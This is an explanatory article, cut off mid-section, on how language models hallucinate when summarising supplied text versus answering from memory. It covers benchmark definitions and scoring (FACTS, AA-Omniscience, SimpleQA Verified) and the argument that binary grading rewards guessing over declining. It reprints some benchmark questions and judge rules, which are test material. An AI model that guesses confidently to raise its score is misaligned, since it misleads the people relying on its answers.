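# How reliably language models transform supplied text, compared with answering from memory

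## What it means for a claim to be supported

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of writing, to predict how a text continues. People may give the program a text, called the source text, and ask for a summary, translation or corrected draft of it, or they may ask a question and supply nothing else. Answering with no source text and no search is answering from memory, which researchers also call closed-book answering. Both uses can produce statements that nothing supports, usually called hallucinations. Researchers disagree about what the word covers, and much of the disagreement is over whether a statement should be supported by a particular document or by the facts of the world.

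### How a summary comes to draw on memory

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it takes in all the text so far, which includes the user's instructions, any source text and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusted until the predictions were good. The system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. The weights stay fixed throughout. They hold whatever the model retains from its training, and every step uses them, whether or not the input includes a document.

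A summary can contain information that its source lacks. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had early language models condense BBC news articles into one sentence each. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and did not give the year of the election. A summary from an early GPT model correctly placed it in 2016. The same sentence renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", though no Conservative MP of that name exists, and a reader could not tell from the wording which addition was correct.

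Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that associations in the prompt can also dominate a model's prediction, so that an answer fits the wording but is wrong. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Copying from the text and recalling from the weights seem to involve partly separate mechanisms, which matters most when they would give different answers.

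### Three settings, and what counts as true in each

Besides using source text or memory, a model can answer from documents that a system searches for and gives to it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Basing an answer on documents is called grounding, whether the user or the system supplied them.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes each setting by what counts as the truth, how much of it the model is given, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. When a model summarises a document, only that document counts as the truth, and the model is given all of it. When a model answers from memory, the real world counts as the truth, and the model is given none of it. When a model uses search, the whole document collection and general knowledge count as the truth, but the model is given only the retrieved documents, which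 override its memory.

Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on whether it is checked against the supplied text or against the facts. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might accept it because it is true.

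### Faithful, factual and unsupported

An output is faithful if it adds nothing to the source text and contradicts nothing in it, beyond what the user asked for. It is factual if it is true, whatever the source text contains. A claim is unsupported if the source text or cited source does not back it or, where there is neither, if it comes with no evidence. An unsupported claim may still be true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) uses the formal term "attributable to identified sources" for a claim that its sources back.

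An invented example shows how the two properties come apart. Suppose a user supplies this report of a drug trial:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults with migraine. Patients who took the drug had, on average, three fewer attacks a month than patients who took a placebo.

Suppose also that the reporter swapped two digits, and the trial really enrolled 204 people. Treatment lasted twelve weeks, a detail that appears in the trial's public registration and nowhere in the report. The other details in the report are correct. A model asked for a summary might write any of these sentences:

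| Output sentence | Relation to the report | Backed by the source | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the drug had, on average, three fewer attacks a month than patients who took a placebo. | Copied | Yes | Yes |
| The placebo group averaged three more attacks a month than the drug group. | Reworded | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment lasted twelve weeks. | True but absent | No | Yes |
| The drug made no difference to the number of attacks. | Contradicts the report | No | No |
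| The trial enrolled 240 adults with migraine. | Faithful to an error | Yes | No |

A model could also write that the trial enrolled 204 adults, which would be true but contradict the report. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a passage states that water has a smell and a summary calls it odourless.

Researchers call a departure from the source an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. In the table, the sentence denying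 any difference is intrinsic and the one about twelve weeks is extrinsic.

Some researchers define these terms differently. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 gives an outdated and factually wrong answer, but does not hallucinate, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, excluding answers in which the model admits doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

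The differences in vocabulary reflect a practical dispute about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept one if it improved the summary. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that their annotators found were wrong, which gives some reason for caution, although the systems were primitive by current standards. Bao and colleagues labelled true additions "benign", and whether these count as hallucinations changes the results considerably. On their deliberately difficult set of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% and ranked fourth of ten models when they counted only clear and unwelcome cases. When they also counted doubtful and benign cases, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. A reader who wants background may find the twelve weeks useful, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell it from a figure that the model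 made up.

### Why the percentages do not share a scale

Tests of memory usually check whether claims are true, while tests on a source text check whether the text supports them. For the five sentences in the table, both tests give an error rate of 40%, but they agree on only one failure, the sentence denying any difference. The test of truth also fails the sentence with the wrong enrolment figure, while the test of support also fails the one about twelve weeks.

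Real benchmarks usually divide along the same line. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, compares answers from memory with a known correct answer. When the model is given a document, it checks whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Some tests of memory work differently. *FActScore* (2023) checks long answers against a chosen source of knowledge, without trying to establish whether a statement is true in general. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) names the lack of an agreed definition as a main obstacle to comparing hallucination rates across benchmarks. Liu and colleagues add that a model can, without contradiction, get better at faithful summaries while getting worse at facts. A headline such as "40% fewer hallucinations" therefore means little unless readers know what the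 testers checked the claims against.

Checking whether the trial report supports a sentence also takes less work than checking whether the sentence is true, because the reader needs only the report. To find out whether treatment really lasted twelve weeks, the reader must first find the registration or some other evidence, and a failed search does not show that the claim is false. Bang and colleagues make the same point about answers from memory, where the truth to check against "could be anywhere in the training data".

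The FACTS test of memory shows how much work checking can take. Three people verified each of its 2,104 questions and answers, and Cheng and colleagues dropped any question for which the annotators could not find a supporting Wikipedia page. Someone who asks a model a new question has no answer checked in this way. The advantage of a source text depends on the text being sound, as the enrolment figure shows. For this reason, one proposal would have scientists use models only to transform text that somebody has already vetted.

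Checking a claim against only the supplied text can still be hard. The passages in *FaithBench* are short, half of them between about 106 and 380 words, and most of the 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. Yet when they worked alone in the first round, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the clearly faithful and clearly unacceptable summaries, but only 0.58 when the questionable ones had their own category. Bao and colleagues had picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary summaries should be easier to judge.

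### Who does the grading

Human graders are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks now rely on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Grading answers from memory is fairly simple. The judge in the FACTS test is given the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and marks the model's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for cases it cannot decide. OpenAI's judge has a more open task. It has web access and looks for factual errors in replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations.

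Judging whether a document backs a long response is harder. Cheng and colleagues use two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own outputs. They tested both on 320 responses that people had already rated, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The precision and recall they publish imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 69 of the grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. A judge that passed everything would have caught no ungrounded responses, but it would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model. Scores from judges like these are probably more useful for ranking models than for estimating the true rate of unsupported claims.

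Judges also have to deal with evasive replies. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company faced challenges, which is fully grounded but doesn't explain the fall. The FACTS judges count such replies as failures.

A program can check a model's output when the right output is fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues propose using chess because software can track the position of every piece and check a model's statements about the board without a human or a second model. A program can also check an edit followed by its inverse, which should restore the original document exactly. String matching is of little use for summaries because it would reject the reworded sentence in the table along with the false one.

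### Rates per answer and rates per claim

The last choice is whether to count answers or claims. A per-answer rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, and a per-claim rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported. *FActScore* works per claim. It splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that the chosen source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the assumptions behind this method. One is that every atomic fact matters equally, so a wrong dose in a medical summary would lower the score as much as a wrong job title.

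If ten answers contain ten claims each, and five of the hundred claims are false, the error rate per claim is 5%. The share of answers with at least one false claim is 50% if the false claims fall in five different answers, and 10% if they all fall in one. This share also depends on the length of the answers. If each claim independently has a probability p of being false, an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, that probability is about 40% for ten claims and 79% for thirty.

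Published error rates per claim and per response differ in this way. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models that could search the web. The older o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major error. For GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate per claim fell to about a third and the rate per response to about a fifth.

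Refusals also complicate the count, because a model can lower its error rate by abstaining, or declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a small GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its error rate was therefore 26% across all the questions, but 54% across those it attempted.

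Longer answers can hide an improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

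## How models answer from memory, and when they decline

A model can lower its error rate by declining to answer, so a test of memory has to count refusals as well as right and wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts all three, using thousands of difficult professional questions that models must answer from memory. Some leading models guess on most of the questions they fail to answer correctly, while others decline almost all of them.

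### The questions and the three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or discarded the weak ones. For example, several cases could fit a draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python documentation was last changed, because the answer is a fact about a web page and not about Python. The designers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard.

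The model receives each question with an instruction to give only the answer and a warning that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A judge model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable source counts as not attempted.

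If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is that percentage minus the percentage of all questions it answers wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or if it declines every question. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

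Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 with high reasoning answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions and scored about −10.

Models have improved much since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have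 the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. A model that small cannot hold much specialist knowledge, so it presumably ranks third because it often declines to answer.

### Why a 70% hallucination rate does not mean that 70% of answers are wrong

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, incorrectly defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. Under the correct one, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

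Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current leader, is a more recent example. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it got 67.2% of the questions in the older version right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered 23.8% of all the questions wrongly. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about one attempt in four was wrong.

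In the same report, Fable 5.1 has the same net score as the earlier Claude Fable 5, which had lower accuracy and a lower hallucination rate. A much more cautious model could also have reached that score. The last column below shows a hypothetical model with a hallucination rate of 4%, about the same as Gemini 4 Argon's, and just enough correct answers to match the other two models' net score.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Invented cautious model |
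|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 67.2% | 65.4% | 45.6% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 23.8% | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| Partly right or declined | 9.0% | 12.6% | 52.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 72.6% | 63.6% | 4.0% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Wrong, of all right and wrong answers | 26% | 25% | 5% |

The cautious model is wrong in about one of every 22 answers it gives, so it would be much safer for someone who cannot check them. Fable 5.1 answers nearly 50% more questions correctly and might be preferable when the answers are easy to check.

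By the same arithmetic, the current leader, Fable 5.2, answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, since its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% it does not get right. Gemini 4 Argon answers at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy, because its wrong answers are only 4% of the questions it does not get right.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. The rate shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it should be read alongside the model's accuracy.

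### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the OpenAI article of the same name, traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the model to give useful answers. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

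Their argument about pretraining starts with a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text, while the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this quiz. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

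error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the model with the training text. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to the accepted statements.

The proof considers the two possible mistakes in the quiz. The rule accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors that the rule accepts is no larger than the probability that the model generates one of those accepted errors. A valid statement that the rule rejects lies below the threshold, where the model and the training text place the same total probability to within δ. Valid statements hold at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, since there are at most |V| of them and each has no more than 1/|E|. The rest is the probability that the model generates an error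 below the threshold. Adding the two parts gives the bound, and the factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the quiz.

In the formula's terms, a person's birthday has one right answer and, leaving out 29 February, 364 wrong ones. A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it would reject every date in the quiz and be wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model generates a birthday. A random guess is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

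Kalai and colleagues argue that good training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by raising or lowering the probability of a whole group of statements. A small δ is a form of calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still make errors, because it may correctly give each possible birthday a tiny probability and still produce one of them when it has to complete the sentence.

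### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from a name the way it can work out the plural of an unfamiliar noun from thousands of others. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will meet such a fact without having learned it. In a large sample, the proportion of draws that produced an item seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new.

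Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions in the same kind of text would then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It can only guess at those, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of facts seen once, minus δ and some terms that become small when there is a lot of training data and many possible wrong answers.

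More training data would help with the facts it contains, but some facts will always appear only once or never. The result also depends on the model's output resembling the text it learned from. Writers seldom state that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a model that closely matches their documents will seldom produce such a statement. A model that declines can avoid the bound, because declining makes its output less like the documents and so increases δ.

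### When an answer is worth the risk

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but the tests developers use to measure progress often don't reward declining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal.

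A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and a refusal earns 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − k(1 − q)

Kalai and colleagues propose setting k = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. Answering is then better than declining when

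q > (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > t(1 − q). The qt terms cancel, leaving q > t. The model does best by answering when its confidence is above t and declining when it is below. A penalty of 9 points corresponds to a threshold of 90%, and a penalty of half a point to a threshold of one third.

The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, which makes t equal to 50%. Of the two Claude models in the table, Fable 5.1 had 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones. Its extra answers were in effect right half the time, so they didn't change its net score. Anthropic found a similar pattern in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer questions from memory than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

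All three models in the table have the same net score only because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. With a penalty of half a point, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 55 points and the cautious model 44 or 45. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.1 would score −147 and the cautious model 26. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be higher for questions about drug doses than for quiz questions.

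For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can adjust its caution to it. AA-Omniscience only warns that saying you don't know is better than answering wrongly. A model that answers at 40% confidence loses points on average under the scoring rule, but the instructions don't set a confidence threshold for answering.

SimpleQA Verified, a test of 1,000 short factual questions, penalizes guessing less than AA-Omniscience does. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made it by removing duplicates and questions with faulty answers from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. The formula is 2c/(N + m), where c is the number of right answers, N the number of questions and m the number of attempts. One more attempt,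 with probability q of being right, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score when q is more than half of the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the original results with an F1 of 55.6%, and at that level a guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is above about 28%.

Scores on it rose quickly. In November 2025, Google reported scores of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Parametric, Google's other test of memory.

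### Objections to the theory and the test

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some readers have taken the mathematics to mean that it is. They give the example of a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else, which would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text. The AA-Omniscience results support their conclusion, since the Gemini 4 models received the same kind of instruction as Fable 5.2 but gave far fewer wrong answers when they lacked the right one.

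It is harder to show that grading makes models guess. The argument is plausible, because developers compete on published scores and most of those scores have rewarded guessing. But Google's and Anthropic's models differ in many ways besides the tests their developers had in mind, so the leaderboard cannot isolate the effect of grading. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis has already shifted some of the incentives by including the hallucination rate in its general index of model ability, with a weight of 5%, compared with 10% for accuracy.

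Users may also dislike a cautious model. The invented one in the table leaves more than half of the questions without a full answer, and many people would probably switch to a product that answered them. But the designers chose questions that models find hard, so a cautious model would have less reason to decline in everyday use. For the same reason, the 12% error rate of Fable 5.2 is not an estimate of how often it is wrong in ordinary conversation.

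Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their test. All the questions are in English, many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5 helped write the questions, which may favour related models. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 in 2025. No model declined more than 58% of the questions, and a score of zero would no longer rank high now that the best net score is 67. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer, which by the rule above would lower the threshold for answering from a half to a third.

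Some of the grading rules are also questionable. In the first version, the judge model's instructions count "1.5" as wrong when the correct software version is "1.5.0", although they describe the answer as correct but incomplete. Another example is a question about which philosopher first proposed a well-known thought experiment. The reply is that the model doesn't know, but that the philosopher could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, and the instructions count the reply as not attempted. That seems a fair way to treat a reply expressing doubt, but it gives a useful hint the same score as no answer. Such cases could change a model's score slightly, but they could hardly account for the gap between rates of 4% and 57%.

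### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found part of the mechanism that controls whether a model answers or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

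When a user asks a question, one group of features is active by default and leads the model to say that it cannot answer. If the question contains a familiar name, a second group becomes active and suppresses the first. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name, the second group suppressed the first, and the model answered basketball. When the question was about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, the first group stayed active and the model declined.

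The researchers then switched on the features for a known answer while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and it replied that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the behaviour.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, even though the model could not recall the right paper. The model would probably have declined if the name had been obscure.

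This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues fairly well. Pretraining teaches a model to complete sentences plausibly, and post-training adds a tendency to decline that a familiar name can switch off. But the evidence comes from a handful of questions put to one older model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer models may work differently. If the mechanism is common, the riskiest questions for a model to answer from memory are about people and subjects that appeared in its training data often enough for it to recognise them, but about which it learned little.

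## The same models tested with and without a source

A document about a subject can make up for what a model failed to learn about it. Google's FACTS suite tests the same models from memory, with a search tool and on supplied documents, but each test has its own questions and its own standard for passing, so the gap between two scores may reflect the tests more than the model. Experiments that ask a model the same questions with and without the relevant document show more clearly how much the document helps, and the gain is usually large.

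Cheng and colleagues average four tests into one overall FACTS score. The fourth test uses images. Google has published about half of the questions. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, keeps the other half private and runs the models itself, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

### How Google chose the questions

The memory test, FACTS Parametric, is built from questions that many users had shown an interest in, favouring those on the least common topics. One example is "Who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*?" Each question has a single short answer that should not change over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, proposed the answers, and the team kept those that a Wikipedia page supported. They then put the questions to five open-weight models and removed every question that any of them answered correctly from memory.

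FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts. The largest group, 932 questions, replaces a name with a description, so that a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Others require combining several Wikipedia pages or linking entries in Google's database of facts. People wrote another 328 and checked that the answer wasn't on the first page of search results and that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. Finally, the team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All the models use the same search engine, Brave.

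FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples, each with a supplied document (Google DeepMind, 2024). Contractors chose documents of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and wrote requests for summaries, rewrites and answers to questions. In one example, the user supplies a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40 and asks for a summary of three kinds of complication. The model is instructed to use only the document. The contractors avoided requests that need mathematics or expert knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues do not describe removing any requests because models handled them well.

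### How far to trust the grades

In the memory and search tests, a judge model compares each short reply with a known answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply from memory three times, and the score is the average. A mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 ranked the tested models in the same order, which shows that the judge models agree with one another, but Cheng and colleagues publish no figure for how well they agree with people. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the search test, also with no published comparison with human grading. Grading errors should be fairly rare when the answer is a name or a number.

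The grounding judges have a harder task and make many more mistakes. Of the 320 responses that people had rated, 68 were ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33. The judges in the first version of the test were much more lenient. The published figures imply that, with their original prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 10 of the 68, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 and GPT-4o 20. A Gemini 2.0 Flash model led that version in December 2024 with 83.6%, but scores from those judges can't be compared with scores from the current ones.

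The current judges also fail many grounded responses. On average, they passed 78% of the responses that people called grounded and 42% of those that people called ungrounded. At these rates, a model that never departed from its document would score about 78% on the benchmark, and a wholly ungrounded model would score about 42%. The rates on the benchmark can't be exactly the same, since o3 scored only 36%, though evasive replies also count as failures and may explain part of the difference. Still, a grounding score of 70% does not mean that 30% of a model's responses contain an unsupported claim.

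### The scores in December 2025

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models for the launch. The table gives the scores of six and the share of questions each declined to answer, all as percentages. The margins of error on the scores are about two points either way, except for Claude's grounding score, where it is 3.3.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search | Declined from memory | Declined with search |
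|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 14.0 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 22.5 |

These models are now a year old. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead on Kaggle's board, with 85.6% on search and 67.7% overall. That overall score is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% at launch, so the board's later figures may not be directly comparable with those in the table.

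### Why the columns cannot be subtracted

Claude 4.5 Opus scored twice as high on grounding as on memory, while o3 scored 21 points lower on grounding than on memory. This does not mean that a document doubles Claude's reliability or makes o3 much less reliable.

The memory scores are low partly because Google removed the easier questions. If the filter took out half of the original questions, and Claude 4.5 Opus could have answered 95% of those, the model would have scored about 63% on the unfiltered set, slightly above its grounding score. The search questions went through different filters, several of which used Gemini models. That may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the final filtering, came last of the 15 models on search.

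Grounding scores are also low because a grounded response may contain dozens of claims, and a single unsupported one is enough to fail it, while an answer from memory contains only one fact. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a model that makes 20 claims per response would score only 74% on grounding.

### What the table does show

Comparisons within a column are safer, because the same judges score every model on the same questions. They show that remembering facts and keeping to a document are largely separate skills. o3 ranked fourth of 15 on memory and fourteenth on grounding, while GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth on memory and seventh on grounding. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.28 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models.

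A newer model can also get better at answering from memory while getting worse at answering from a supplied source. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the memory score rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, while the grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. Both changes are larger than the margins of error. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the launch announcement, mentions the improvement in memory and 55% fewer errors on search, but not the fall in grounding.

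The margins of error cover only chance variation, and the judges could also be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 grade the grounding test and ranked second and third on it, with two other Gemini models first and fourth. Bias towards models from the same developer can't fully explain the ranking, because OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 did poorly. It also doesn't obviously explain the drop in score from the older Gemini model to the newer one, although a judge could score the older model's style higher.

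For anyone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers, how often a model declines to answer matters as well as its score. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the memory questions and got about 16% wrong, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered nearly all of them. On the search questions, Claude 4.5 Opus got about 10% wrong and Gemini 3 Pro about 12%, even though Gemini's score was more than ten points higher.

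GPT-5 mini declined to answer far less often on the search test than on the memory test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more often (12.6% with search, 1.9% from memory). Gemini may have declined more because a failed search is a clearer sign that a model lacks the answer than a failure of memory is. But the two tests use different questions, which could also explain the difference.

The suite's paper has one result comparing performance with and without search on the same set of questions. Before the final filtering, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it on questions with substituted descriptions. The gain is small because the models had to find the right pages as well as read them.

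### Identical questions, with and without the page

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the models the right page. Annotators wrote 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with a list of three to ten items as its answer. One question was which songs that Bruno Mars both performed and choreographed were nominated for an MTV choreography award between 2010 and 2024. Models first answered from memory. Some then answered the same questions with the source page in the prompt, under the same formatting instructions and scoring.

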